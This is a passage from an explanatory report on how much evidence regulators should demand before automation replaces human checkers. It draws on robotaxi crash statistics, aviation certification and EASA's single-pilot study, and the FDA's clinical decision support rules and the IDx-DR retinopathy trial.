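If the specialists miss 308 tumours in their 154,000 cases, a machine that misses 320 in its own 154,000 passes. A machine that misses 330 fails, because the difference plus the allowance for chance is just over the margin.

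Halving the margin quadruples the trial to about 617,000 cases per arm, which gives investigators a practical reason to choose a wide one. But a margin of 0.04 points would allow up to 800 additional missed cases a year in a programme that screens two million people. Whether that is acceptable is a judgement that depends on what the hospital gains in return, such as shorter waits. The losses can also add up: if a hospital replaces its software five times, and each version is worse than the last by the full 0.04 points, the miss rate doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 percent. Investigators therefore need to compare later versions with the original specialists as well as with the previous version.

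The choice of test also determines who bears the burden of proof. Kalra and Paddock's test assumes that the car is no safer than a human driver unless the data contradict this. In an appendix, Butler and Finelli describe a test that instead assumes the system is as reliable as it needs to be. Very little data will not overturn either assumption, so the human stays under the first test and is replaced under the second. A regulator that accepts "no significant difference" as proof of safety has put the burden on the objectors, perhaps without meaning to.

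Kalra and Paddock mention that a non-inferiority test could reduce the mileage required if people would accept cars slightly worse than human drivers but expected them to be better. By their formula, a 10 percent margin would cut the requirement for a car that is actually 20 percent safer from 11 billion miles to about 5 billion, which would still take their fleet about 230 years to drive.

### What the removed person contributed

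When a person already checks a machine's proposals, removing the person loses the errors they would have caught, but it also gets rid of the errors they would have introduced. Let m be the share of cases in which the machine is wrong, h the share of those errors that the human misses, and o the share of the machine's correct proposals that the human wrongly overrides. The error rates are

with the human: mh + (1 − m)o

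without the human: m.

In an invented case, the machine errs 2 percent of the time (m), and the human misses 70 percent of those errors (h) and overrides 0.5 percent of the machine's correct proposals (o). In 10,000 cases, the machine makes 200 errors, of which the human catches 60 and misses 140. The human also overrides 49 of the 9,800 correct proposals, which brings the total to 189 errors, or 1.89 percent. Without the human, the rate would be 2 percent, so the human prevents 11 errors on balance.

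The human breaks even when the errors caught equal the errors introduced, which happens when

1 − h = (1 − m)o / m.

In this example the right-hand side is 0.98 × 0.005 / 0.02, or 24.5 percent. A person who catches less than that share of the machine's errors makes the results worse. The break-even share rises as the machine improves. If m falls to 1 percent and o stays the same, the human must catch 49.5 percent of the errors, and if m falls to 0.2 percent, even a human who catches every machine error adds more errors than they remove. In practice, trust in a better machine may lower o, but it may also raise h. A human who approves everything has an h of 100 percent and an o of zero, so the error rate is m with or without them.

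A hospital can't find h by testing its radiologists on ordinary scans. Littlewood and Strigini's point about hard inputs probably applies here too, because the scans the software misreads are likely to be harder than average for people. A radiologist who misses 10 percent of tumours overall might miss 70 percent of those the software has missed, and automation bias could raise that figure further. Tests with planted errors will also overstate the checker's ability if the planted errors are more obvious than the machine's real ones, as a missing digit in an income may be.

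An operator can measure the person's net effect without knowing m or h. When the human agrees with the machine, the outcome is the same either way, so only the overrides matter. The operator can save the machine's original proposals, have independent experts judge every override, and subtract the number of harmful overrides from the number of helpful ones. With the invented figures, the operator would need about 56,000 cases for an 80 percent chance of showing that the human helps at all, but the experts would have to judge only the 600 or so overrides. Comparing separate groups with and without the human would take about 195,000 cases in each.

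These calculations count every error equally, but errors rarely do equal harm. If each machine error does ten times as much harm as a wrong override, the total harm in the example is 2,000 units without the human and 1,449 with them (140 × 10 + 49). Removing the human then does far more harm than the error rates suggest, and the break-even catch rate drops to 2.45 percent. If a wrong override is instead five times as harmful as a machine error, the human raises the total harm from 200 units to 385, and even catching every machine error would not justify keeping them.

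Machine errors also differ in severity. Suppose 10 of the 200 are grave, with a weight of 100 each, and all other errors, including wrong overrides, have a weight of 1.

| Arrangement | Errors in 10,000 cases | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 200 | 1,190 |
| Human catches all 10 grave errors and 50 others | 189 | 189 |
| Human catches 60 minor errors and no grave ones | 189 | 1,179 |

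The two humans have the same error rate, but one prevents 84 percent of the harm and the other about 1 percent. An operator who wants to remove either of them needs to know which errors that person catches. Finding out takes much more data than measuring the error rate, because only ten grave errors occur in every 10,000 cases.

### Choosing the comparator

A machine can beat the average practitioner and still fall short of the best, so an advocate on either side can pick the comparator that favors their case. Where a person already checks the machine, another possible comparator is the machine and checker together. The machine in the example errs in 2 percent of cases, which might be better than a practitioner working alone but is slightly worse than the pair's error rate of 1.89 percent.

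Waymo compares its cars with the average driver in the places where they operate, because it wants to know how its cars change current conditions. That average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo has also compared its cars' ability to avoid collisions with that of a modelled driver who is unimpaired and always watching the hazard. It could not compare crash rates in the same way, because nobody records how many miles such drivers travel. It also found no suitable public data on taxi drivers. More demanding benchmarks are often harder to measure, which favours using the average driver for reasons unrelated to safety.

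It is reasonable to compare a machine with the best practitioner when the patient would otherwise have seen that practitioner. For other patients, requiring the machine to match the best practitioner can prevent the use of one that is better than the care they actually get.

A fixed target avoids the need to measure human performance, but it can go out of date. The US road death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, according to Kalra and Paddock, largely because of better vehicle design. If the target had been set at the 1994 rate, a car that just met it in 2013 would have had a death rate almost 60 percent higher than the human-driven traffic around it.

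An operator can cut staff and then use the resulting backlog to argue that the machine should be compared with having no human at all. A regulator should therefore ask why no human is available.

The alternative to automation may also be something other than the current system. In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper (2026) argues that even if robotaxis prove less dangerous, many better ways exist to prevent fatal crashes. That is a good reason to spend public money on those measures instead, but a weak reason to ban a safer car that is privately funded.

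The best comparator for an automated system is usually the arrangement it would replace. Where software already assists a practitioner, that means the practitioner and the software working together on the same kinds of cases. Outperforming an unassisted practitioner proves little, because the practitioner no longer works unassisted. A fixed limit on grave errors is also sensible, since the existing arrangement may itself be poor.

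Even a well-chosen human comparator is of little use if its errors are counted differently from the automation's. Robotaxi companies must report minor contacts that a human driver might never mention, and Waymo cites a government estimate that 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American body funded by car insurers, reports a study that corrected for this difference. The researchers judged that only 22 percent of 736 reported crashes on public roads with the automation engaged were serious enough for a police report. Comparing all 736 with police records of human drivers' crashes would have made the robotaxis look more than four times as dangerous as they were.

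### What an average hides

After that correction, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million driverless miles, 68 percent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The study covered about 50 million miles in four cities between 2021 and 2024. The average conceals the result in one of those cities, Austin, where Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the driverless cars had the higher rate. Waymo's own figures to March 2026 put its injury crashes in Austin 79 percent below the human benchmark. The two counts cover different periods and different kinds of crash, so the earlier result may reflect a local problem that the company has since fixed, or it may be chance.

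A machine can make fewer errors than people on average and still do much worse in a rare group of cases. Suppose people err in 2 percent of cases, ordinary or unusual, while a machine errs in 1 percent of ordinary cases but in half of an unusual 1 percent. The machine's average error rate is 1.49 percent, which is lower than the human rate, but its rate in the unusual group is 25 times the human one. A random test of 1,000 cases would include only about ten from that group. Testers can deliberately collect more, but only if they already suspect a problem there. Cases missing from the test have no effect on the average. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have raised this concern about Waymo, whose cars in the data drove only on urban roads that the company had already mapped.

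A machine with the same average error rate as people can still be more dangerous if its errors are correlated. A hundred loan officers make different mistakes on different days, and a colleague may notice some of them. If one program replaces them all, a single fault affects every similar application until someone finds it. One lender might wrongly refuse about 100 applications every month, while another wrongly refuses none in 99 months out of 100 and 10,000 in the other. Both average 100 wrong refusals a month, but a year of records from the second lender could show none.

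The rule of three also assumes that cases are independent, so it is less reliable when they are correlated. A million error-free decisions made in one week under similar conditions may provide only as much evidence as a few independent trials about how the software performs in a recession or against a new kind of fraud.

Failure rates can also change over time. A trial tests the machine on cases from one period, and scanners, borrowers and slang all change afterwards. Littlewood and Strigini warn that testers can't carry a reliability figure over from one environment to another, and a changed environment is in effect a new one. A person checking each case might notice that something is wrong, so an operator who removes that person needs another way to find out.

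Regular audits of a random sample can detect a rise in the error rate if the sample is large enough. If an operator audits 1,000 cases a month and the error rate doubles from 2 to 4 percent, the auditors will find about 40 errors instead of 20, which is hard to miss. If the rate doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 percent, they will find about four instead of two. Because finding only two errors is still common at the higher rate, the change could go unnoticed for months.

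## Equivalent safety: the standard for replacing flight crew

Aviation regulators want most of the proof before new equipment carries passengers, because a crash can't be reversed the way a lender can reverse a wrong refusal. Manufacturers have supplied enough proof to let autopilots land airliners in fog and to eliminate the flight engineer, the crew member who used to manage the engines, fuel and electrical systems, but not enough to eliminate the second pilot, even for part of a flight.

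"Equivalent level of safety" is a term from certification law. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may approve a design that does not literally comply with a requirement if the applicant shows that other features compensate. EASA applies the same test to crew size, using today's multi-crew operations as the baseline.

### One in a billion

The main rule on aircraft systems is section 25.1309 in both the US regulations (14 CFR) and EASA's certification specifications for large aeroplanes (CS-25). The manufacturer works out what could go wrong with each system, such as every cockpit display going blank, and classifies these failure conditions by the harm they would do. It must then show that each is rare enough for its class. The table gives the probabilities in the official guidance and the software level that normally goes with each class.

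| Class | Effect | Highest average probability per flying hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | A little more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, or a significant loss of safety margin | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to perform reliably, or a few deaths or serious injuries | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A |

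Regulators derived the billion from the accident record. Airliners had suffered about one serious accident per million flying hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused roughly a tenth of these. New designs should do no worse, which allows one such accident in ten million hours. The regulators then assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

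(1 / 10,000,000) / 100 = 1 / 1,000,000,000.

The target therefore began as a comparison with existing aircraft, and the number 100 was openly arbitrary.

Also, no single failure may cause a catastrophic failure condition, however unlikely the manufacturer thinks that failure is. This protects passengers against bad estimates. An engineer may calculate that a valve will jam once in a trillion hours and be wrong by a factor of a million, but the mistake is less likely to kill anyone if a second, independent part also has to fail.

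Software doesn't wear out the way a valve does, and testing cannot show failure rates this low, so certifiers ask for evidence of how the developer produced the software. The industry standard, DO-178C, sets 71 objectives for level A software and 26 for level D. At level A, the developer must trace the code to written requirements and show by testing that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself.

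The classes depend partly on how well the pilots can cope. Suppose a hydraulic failure would keep two pilots busy for ten minutes, and the manufacturer classes it as major. If the same failure would overwhelm a pilot flying alone, it becomes hazardous, and the permitted probability falls by a factor of 100. Removing a pilot therefore reopens the safety case even for unchanged equipment. The classes can also be wrong if the assumptions about pilots are wrong, as they were for the Boeing 737 MAX.

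### Automatic landing

In the 1960s, British engineers wanted airliners to land in fog too thick for pilots to see the runway in time. Crews diverted to other airports in such fog, so there was no record of human landings to compare with. The Air Registration Board, then Britain's airworthiness authority, used the record of ordinary landings. Pilots had roughly one fatal accident per million landings, and the Board asked automatic landing to be ten times safer, with at most one per ten million.

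With a target per landing, designers could calculate whether a system was safe enough. Suppose a single autopilot fails once in 1,000 hours and a failure is fatal only in the last 30 seconds before touchdown. The chance of a fatal failure is then one in 120,000 landings, over 80 times the target. With three autopilots that vote, a fatal failure requires two to fail in the same 30 seconds, which would happen about once in five billion landings if the failures were independent. Hawker Siddeley's Trident airliner used three such channels, and in June 1965 a Trident made the first automatic touchdown with fare-paying passengers.

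Current rules keep the same approach. EASA and the FAA allow the wheels to touch down too early (less than about 60 metres past the start of the runway) no more than once in a million landings, and set the same limit for touching down too late. EASA also sets a limit of one in 100,000 when a factor such as the wind is at its worst permitted value, so a system can't pass if it is safe on average but dangerous in a strong crosswind. Nobody can fly millions of test landings, so manufacturers simulate them and check the simulation against a much smaller number of real ones.

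The rules also distinguish between fail-passive and fail-operational systems. When a fail-passive system fails, it disconnects and leaves the aircraft in trim so that the pilot can take over. The rules therefore set a height at which the pilot must be able to see enough to continue. A fail-operational system completes the landing despite a failure. EU operators using one can obtain approval to land when visibility along the runway is only 75 metres, a distance that an airliner covers in about a second. The pilots still watch the instruments and can abandon the approach, but they can't visually check the touchdown in time to correct it. They are therefore only a nominal check on touchdown errors, and the authorities have accepted this because the system's own reliability meets the target.

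### The flight engineer

Until the mid-1960s, US rules required a flight engineer on any airliner heavier than 80,000 pounds, regardless of cockpit design. The FAA replaced the weight limit with a workload test that is still in the rules. The manufacturer must show that the proposed crew can control the flight path, avoid collisions, navigate, communicate, run the engines and systems, and make command decisions (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025, *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*).

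Douglas and Boeing built two-pilot jets under the new test, but the Air Line Pilots Association, the pilots' union, wanted a third crew member in the next generation of jets and threatened a stoppage. In March 1981 President Reagan appointed a three-member task force, chaired by the former FAA head John McLucas, to decide whether two people could safely fly the new jets. It heard from pilots, airlines and manufacturers and reviewed the safety record. In July it concluded that two pilots could safely fly the DC-9-80, which the FAA had already certified, and that safety did not justify adding a third. It expected the same to be true of the Boeing 757, the Boeing 767 and the Airbus A310. The union had agreed to accept the result, and the flight engineer gradually disappeared from new airliners.

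The task force had evidence about flying without a flight engineer that nobody has about flying without a second pilot. Two-pilot jets had carried passengers since the 1960s, and some US airlines flew the Boeing 737 with three people in the cockpit while others flew it with two. That is about as close to a controlled trial as aviation gets. New displays and automatic monitoring had also taken over much of the engineer's work, so airlines were comparing two pilots in a redesigned cockpit with three people in an old one.

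The burden of proof had also shifted. Because the FAA had already certified a two-person DC-9-80, the task force asked whether safety justified adding a crew member, whereas EASA asks whether safety permits removing one. When the evidence is weak, the task force's question favours the smaller crew and EASA's favours the larger one.

### One pilot in cruise

The EASA-commissioned study published in June 2025 covered flying with one pilot at the controls during cruise and with one pilot for the whole flight. Researchers from the Dutch and German aerospace centres examined scenarios from radio calls to engine fires, asking what would change if one pilot were resting. They used published research, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. The first experiment studied sleep, fatigue and boredom in an Airbus A320 simulator, and the second studied normal flight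 and equipment failures in an A350 simulator.

Rutten and colleagues looked for something to replace each thing the second pilot does. In the procedure they tested, one pilot is away for 150 minutes, including time to wake up and hear a briefing. Current guidance already lets a pilot nap at the controls for up to 45 minutes and then take 20 minutes to recover.

| What the second pilot provides | Possible substitute | Finding |
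|---|---|---|
| Notices that a colleague is incapacitated, after 90 seconds on average in an older simulator study | Cameras and sensors, a button to press at intervals, visits from cabin crew | No single instrument detects every kind of incapacitation, and periodic visits may come too late |
| Can take over immediately | A pilot woken from sleep | Sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, can last 35 minutes |
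| Checks the other pilot's decisions | Software and self-checking | Software can check some predictable tasks, but not all |
| Helps a tired colleague stay alert | Cabin crew visits and alertness monitoring | 80 percent of crews in the A320 experiment reported high fatigue during the segment with one pilot |
| Lets the other pilot leave the seat | None while the colleague sleeps | Healthy pilots need the toilet about every two hours |

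Some of these losses occurred in the experiments. During a simulated medical emergency in the cabin, a lone pilot chose the wrong airport to divert to. The mistake went uncorrected until the other pilot returned and the two worked through the decision together. Several pilots in the A320 experiment believed they had briefly fallen asleep while in sole charge.

Other results were more favourable. Pilots found the workload of a normal cruise comfortable, and crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as without one. But few crews took part, and in the fire test the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. A sudden loss of cabin pressure would be much harder to handle. At 35,000 feet, people can typically act effectively for 15 to 30 seconds. In that time, a sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand what had happened and put on a mask.

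Because of these gaps, Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate equivalent safety. This is a weaker conclusion than a finding that flying with one pilot is less safe.

### What the second pilot is worth

Medical regulators already use the one-in-a-billion target for pilots, through what they call the 1 percent rule. It lets a pilot fly in a two-person crew if the pilot's risk of sudden incapacitation is no more than 1 percent a year, or about one in a million per hour. Roughly a tenth of a typical flight is close enough to the ground for a slow handover to be fatal. If the second pilot then fails to recover the aircraft one time in 100,

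(1 / 1,000,000) × (1 / 10) × (1 / 100) = 1 / 1,000,000,000.

If a single pilot flew the whole flight with no substitute, every complete incapacitation would cause a crash, or one crash per million hours. Automation would have to save the aircraft in at least 999 of 1,000 cases to bring the rate back to the target. By the rule of three, 3,000 realistic trials without a failure would support that figure, which is feasible in a simulator.

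Partial incapacitation is a harder problem than complete incapacitation, because the pilot may keep flying and make poor decisions. Of the 6,300 pilots who answered the survey, 4,161 gave details of incapacitation or impairment. Their answers suggest that pilots notice a subtle case in a colleague about twice in every 1,000 flying hours, which is 2,000 times the rate of complete incapacitation assumed above. The survey didn't define "subtle", and the figure probably includes ordinary tiredness. Most such cases would never cause a crash, but nobody knows how many would if no colleague were there to notice.

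Figures from the 1980s in the companion report show why pilots value having a second pilot. In US charter and other on-demand flying, 32 cases of incapacitation led to 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. In scheduled airline flying, the other pilot landed safely in all 51 cases, although the two groups also flew different aircraft. Second pilots who fail nearly 6 percent of the time could still have landed safely in all 51 cases. This record alone therefore doesn't prove the 1-in-100 figure in the medical rule, and manufacturers have to match a human safeguard whose reliability is uncertain.

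### One pilot throughout

Removing the second pilot for the whole flight raises the same problems in the phases of flight that leave the least time to solve them. Extending the rules for small aircraft would not meet the standard, because regulators accept a lower level of safety in small aircraft, partly because fewer people would die in a crash. Carrying a colleague in the cabin who is trained to take over, or assigning a pilot on the ground to each flight, would reduce the savings. A ground pilot who watches several flights would be cheaper, but would need a secure radio link and might have to take charge suddenly after hours of boredom.

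The remaining option is automation that can fly and land the aircraft if the pilot collapses. Rutten and colleagues point out that this requires an aircraft capable of autonomous flight. The pilot would be there mainly to make unforeseen decisions after long periods with little to do, and researchers don't yet understand how well people decide under those conditions. A manufacturer that proved this automation good enough would have done most of what is needed to justify removing both pilots.

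### Makers, unions and regulators

Manufacturers argue that existing automation, with new systems and training, can support a lone pilot in cruise. In a 2022 presentation, Airbus said its aims included managing incapacitation and drowsiness, reducing workload, helping with system failures and allowing a safe lavatory break. The manufacturers didn't tell the researchers how they would achieve these aims, possibly for good commercial reasons, but a regulator can't count equipment it hasn't seen as evidence of safety.

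The savings are also uncertain. The proposal aims partly to reduce the number of pilots on long flights, which now carry extra crew so that pilots can rest. Rutten and colleagues found that most airline costs would stay the same, and expected no economic benefit unless regulators also let pilots work longer hours. If they are right, keeping a second pilot who isn't needed would cost airlines little under today's rules, so the standard of proof for removal should be high.

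EASA accepted the study's conclusion and changed its plans. It will focus on improving cockpit technology for two-pilot crews, and says a future "smart cockpit" might support other arrangements once the technology has proved its benefit in normal two-pilot flying. Testing it with both pilots still aboard could show how often a sensor misses a drowsy pilot or wakes a colleague unnecessarily.

Pilots' unions want the proposal dropped. In *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* (6 December 2026), the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined a campaign led by ALPA and the international pilots' federation. The ITF's civil aviation chair, Sara Nelson, said that "one pilot means no backup" and called the proposal cost-cutting. ALPA's president, Jason Ambrosi, said that two pilots check each other, share the workload and can replace each other. The unions have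 jobs at stake as well as safety, but the study supports all three of Ambrosi's points.

The present two-pilot arrangement also has weaknesses. Walsh (2026), in *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots*, reported that nearly 77 percent of pilots in a European Cockpit Association survey had experienced microsleeps in the cockpit in the previous four weeks. The association represents pilots, and tired pilots may have been more likely to respond. The result still makes a sole pilot look riskier, but it also means that a sole pilot should be compared with two people who are sometimes both tired. Longer rests in cruise might leave pilots fresher for landing, though the EASA study couldn't establish whether they would.

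In the United States, the FAA ended an exemption that had let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citations certified for two. The change has an effective date of 29 September 2026, according to Htin (2026), in *FAA Ends Single-pilot Exemptions for Several Cessna Aircraft*. The exemption had lasted 40 years and covered about 1,250 aircraft, according to Comoglio (2026), in *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*. Other small jets, including the Cessna 525, have certificates that allow a single pilot. Regulators can therefore withdraw permission to fly with fewer people decades after granting it, when owners have arranged their operations around it.

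### When there is no able pilot

Emergency autoland in light aircraft has a different baseline, a plane whose only pilot has collapsed. The passengers probably can't land it, so almost any working system improves their chances. Garmin's Autoland, which the FAA first certified in 2020 on a single-engine Piper, chooses an airport, flies there, lands and stops, while broadcasting its planned actions by radio. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start automatically if it detects that the pilot isn't responding.

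A system that crashed in one landing out of ten would be unacceptable as a routine replacement for a pilot, but it would save nine in ten aircraft whose pilot could no longer fly. Certifiers worry more about the harm it could do when a healthy pilot is flying, by engaging without cause or being hard to switch off. Those failures still have to meet the ordinary limits, because the lower standard of comparison applies only during the emergency.

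The first real use of Autoland didn't fit the comparator. On 20 December 2025, a twin-engine Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado, and the system engaged and landed it safely near Denver. Two pilots and no passengers were aboard. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said that both pilots had put on oxygen masks and could have flown, but that they chose to leave the system in control because of the cloud, ice and mountains around them.

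The decision may well have been wise. It also used a last resort in place of two able pilots under pressure. Outperforming such pilots is a much higher standard than the system had to meet to be certified, and one successful landing is very little evidence of how it would fare in that role. If pilots come to rely on it whenever a flight becomes difficult, regulators will need to ask whether it flies better than they do.

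### Machine learning

A system that watches a pilot's face for drowsiness would probably use machine learning, and one that checks a pilot's decisions might too. Machine learning undermines the usual evidence for software. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) explains that a neural network learns its behaviour from data, so engineers can't trace that behaviour to written requirements as they normally would. Instead, they often test the network on data kept out of its training, which leaves them with the limits of testing that process evidence was meant to avoid.

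Researchers have proposed mathematical proofs, monitors that check the neural network in flight, and conventional systems that limit what it can do. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a review that found no single method sufficient at every level of criticality. EASA's "learning assurance" requires the developer to show that the training data represent the conditions the system will meet, that the system performs adequately on new data, and that it remains stable under small disturbances.

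In guidance from March 2024, EASA said it would initially not accept machine learning trained on labelled examples at the two highest assurance levels, A and B. It limited systems trained without labels to level D, and said it would revisit the restrictions as experience grew. These limits could make it harder to replace the second pilot with a machine learning monitor. If the monitor missed a lone pilot's collapse, the result could be catastrophic, so it might need an assurance level that EASA had closed to machine learning. A manufacturer could perhaps avoid needing that level by adding a conventional backup, such as a button that the pilot must press every few minutes, but a pilot whose judgement is failing may still press it.

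EASA (2026) sorts applications by how much the machine does. The machine assists a person at level 1, acts under human oversight at level 2, and operates with little or no real-time human intervention at level 3. The agency published its first proposed rules in November 2025, covering systems that assist people or work with them. Comments closed in March 2026, but the agency had not published its responses by September, according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

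Draft guidance has gone further than the proposed rules. From June to 12 August, EASA (2026) consulted on guidance for level 3 systems, including some where the human is remote or absent. According to the blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the draft would also let a system with a proven "net safety benefit" qualify at one assurance level lower than usual, unless its failure would be catastrophic. Certification has traditionally considered only the harm a system does when it fails, not the accidents it prevents. Counting both makes sense, but the exception would still exclude the systems most needed to replace a pilot.

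### Protection or a freeze

The flight engineer's removal shows that a crew position can be eliminated even under a demanding safety test. The engineer mostly managed systems, a job designers could automate piece by piece, and airlines already had years of experience flying without one. But the second pilot's job includes noticing when something is wrong with the first, and no airline has a comparable record of flying without that check.

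Whether a single pilot is safe enough depends largely on which two-pilot crew is used for comparison. Suppose that today's crews have 10 accidents in a given number of flights, that one pilot with new equipment would have 8, and that two pilots with the same equipment would have 5. The single pilot would meet EASA's stated standard, which is today's operations, but would be less safe than two pilots with the new equipment. EASA also wants to prove new equipment with two pilots first. By the time it has done so, "today's operations" will have 5 accidents, so any improvement that might help one pilot also raises the standard that one pilot has to meet.

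The decision isn't wrong just because this looks like a freeze. A second pilot who prevents 3 accidents is worth keeping unless the cost is very high, and a regulator who thinks it is should say so instead of calling the two arrangements equivalent. The equivalence test excludes cost. That suits a sector where wrongly removing a pilot can kill hundreds of people and the savings so far look small, but it would be a poor rule for a remote air service that could afford only one pilot and would otherwise have no flights.

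Regulators could also apply the test too literally by requiring a substitute for each thing the second pilot does. EASA aims for an equivalent overall level of safety, so a slower response to one rare emergency could be acceptable if better-rested pilots made fewer mistakes on landing. Nobody has shown that they would. Rutten and colleagues found no good evidence on how long periods alone in a cockpit affect pilots, and EASA's plan to test equipment with two pilots won't provide it. Airlines could gather some by running longer simulator trials and recording what happens during the naps that current rules allow.

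For now, the standard protects passengers more than it obstructs progress, because manufacturers control much of the missing evidence. The standard's weakness is that EASA has not set a pass mark in advance. Manufacturers know that a monitor must detect incapacitation about as well as a colleague does, but they don't know how many missed cases in a given number of trials would be too many. Without that figure, EASA could keep asking for more evidence indefinitely, or relax the standard under commercial pressure without anyone being able to tell.

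## Trial evidence or a clinician who can check: the two routes in medicine

Aircraft makers have to prove that their systems are safe even though two pilots supervise them. By contrast, US law lets the makers of some medical software sell it without first showing a regulator that it works, provided a doctor or nurse can review the reasons behind its advice. Most other software for diagnosis or treatment counts as a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require evidence before it goes on sale.

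Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Software must meet four criteria to qualify, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them. This guidance isn't binding, but it shows makers when the agency intends to act. The examples in the table come from the guidance.

| Criterion | Meets it | Fails it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns | Uses a radiologist's written report | Measures a suspicious spot on the scan itself |
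| 2. Works from medical information of the kind clinicians discuss | A single blood glucose result from a laboratory | Readings from a continuous glucose monitor |
| 3. Supports a clinician's decision without directing it | A ranked list of treatments for an irregular heartbeat | An insulin dose calculated for a patient to act on |
| 4. Lets the clinician independently review the basis for the advice | Treatment options for kidney failure, shown with the guidelines behind them | A sepsis alarm, which leaves too little time for review |

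The first two criteria concern what goes into the software. It may use one laboratory result, but not a series of measurements that forms a pattern, and even five successive intervals between heartbeats count as a pattern. The FDA draws this line partly because it has regulated software that reads images and signals for many years. The line also suits an exemption that depends on a doctor being able to check the software's advice, because a doctor can quickly compare advice with a written report but has to read a scan again to check how software read it.

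Under the third criterion, the software must advise a health care professional, a term that includes nurses and pharmacists. Software that advises patients or their carers is a device. A maker that removes the clinician altogether therefore loses the exemption.

The fourth criterion is meant to keep clinicians from relying primarily on the software. The FDA recommends that makers identify the data the software needs, explain in plain language how it works, describe the studies that tested it, and point out missing or unexpected data for each patient. In two of the agency's examples, disclosure determines whether the product is exempt. Both search a database of clinical studies and rank the authorised treatments, one for cancer and the other for depression. The cancer product gives the doctor the full study reports and identifies the studies that best match the patient, so it is exempt. The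 depression product does neither, so it is a device. The exemption does not require a minimum level of accuracy.

The two routes also place the burden of proof differently. The maker of a device usually has to satisfy the FDA, but often does so by showing that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which means comparing it with older equipment and not with a clinician. For exempt software, the government has to make the case. The health secretary can bring the software back under device law only by finding, after notice and public comment, that it "would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences". Makers of exempt software have no duty under device law to report its failures, so the evidence for such a finding may be hard to get.

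### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA revised its guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January with a small correction. The main change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. Such software still fails the third criterion, because the FDA treats one specific answer as a directive. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency does not intend to enforce device rules. Its examples include software that recommends a particular antibiotic, and software that recommends whether to refer a patient with chronic back pain to a surgeon or treat them conservatively.

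The agency also moved time-critical use from the third criterion to the fourth, reasoning that a clinician in a hurry probably won't have time to review the basis for the advice. The new leniency applies only to software that fails only the third criterion, so urgent software that gives one answer remains a device. For example, the leniency can cover software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble, but not software that predicts heart trouble in the next 24 hours.

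The FDA does not say who decides that only one option is clinically appropriate. Several antibiotics may suit the same infection, and a developer could program the software to show only one. The doctor would then have to work out what the software had left out. A list at least makes the doctor choose, so a single answer probably needs a more careful check. Yet the new policy relaxes the rules for single answers. The agency also doesn't say where urgency begins. It gives examples at 24 hours and at 90 days, so a developer whose software predicts deterioration within a week has to guess whether that counts as urgent.

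Lawyers disagree about how much has changed. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes helpful clarifications but no fundamental deregulation. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* calls the changes a significant shift and includes among them the FDA's withdrawal on 7 January of separate guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. The four criteria are the same, since only Congress can change them. But a company whose product gives one answer may now avoid submitting any evidence, under a policy the FDA could reverse without new legislation.

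### Diabetic eye screening without a specialist

The FDA reviewed IDx-DR as a medical device. The system analyses photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels that can cause blindness, and recommends whether primary care staff should refer the patient to an eye specialist. No clinician interprets the photographs. In April 2018, IDx-DR became the first autonomous diagnostic AI the FDA authorised in any field of medicine.

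*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial that provided the main evidence. The trial enrolled 900 adults with diabetes but no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. If the software rejected the pictures as too poor, the staff tried again, using eye drops to widen the pupils if necessary.

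Certified photographers then took a second set of images, which covered more than twice as much of the retina and also captured depth. Three expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded these by majority vote, without seeing the software's answers. Their grades were the reference standard against which the software was judged. IDx, the system's maker, paid for the trial, but an outside firm locked the software beforehand and kept the company from seeing the results until the end.

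Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease that a test detects, and specificity is the share of people without it that the test clears. The investigators agreed with the FDA in advance on what the trial had to show.

| Measure | Level the trial had to rule out | Level set as the goal | Result (95 percent confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75 percent | 85 percent | 87.2 percent (81.8 to 91.2) |
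| Specificity | 77.5 percent | 82.5 percent | 90.7 percent (88.3 to 92.7) |

The system passed both tests. Its estimated sensitivity exceeded 85 percent, as Abràmoff and colleagues emphasise, but the confidence interval includes values as low as 81.8 percent. The trial therefore ruled out a sensitivity of 75 percent but not one slightly below 85. The result was fairly robust to missing data. Forty participants had no complete grade from the reading centre, and if the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7 percent, still high enough to pass.

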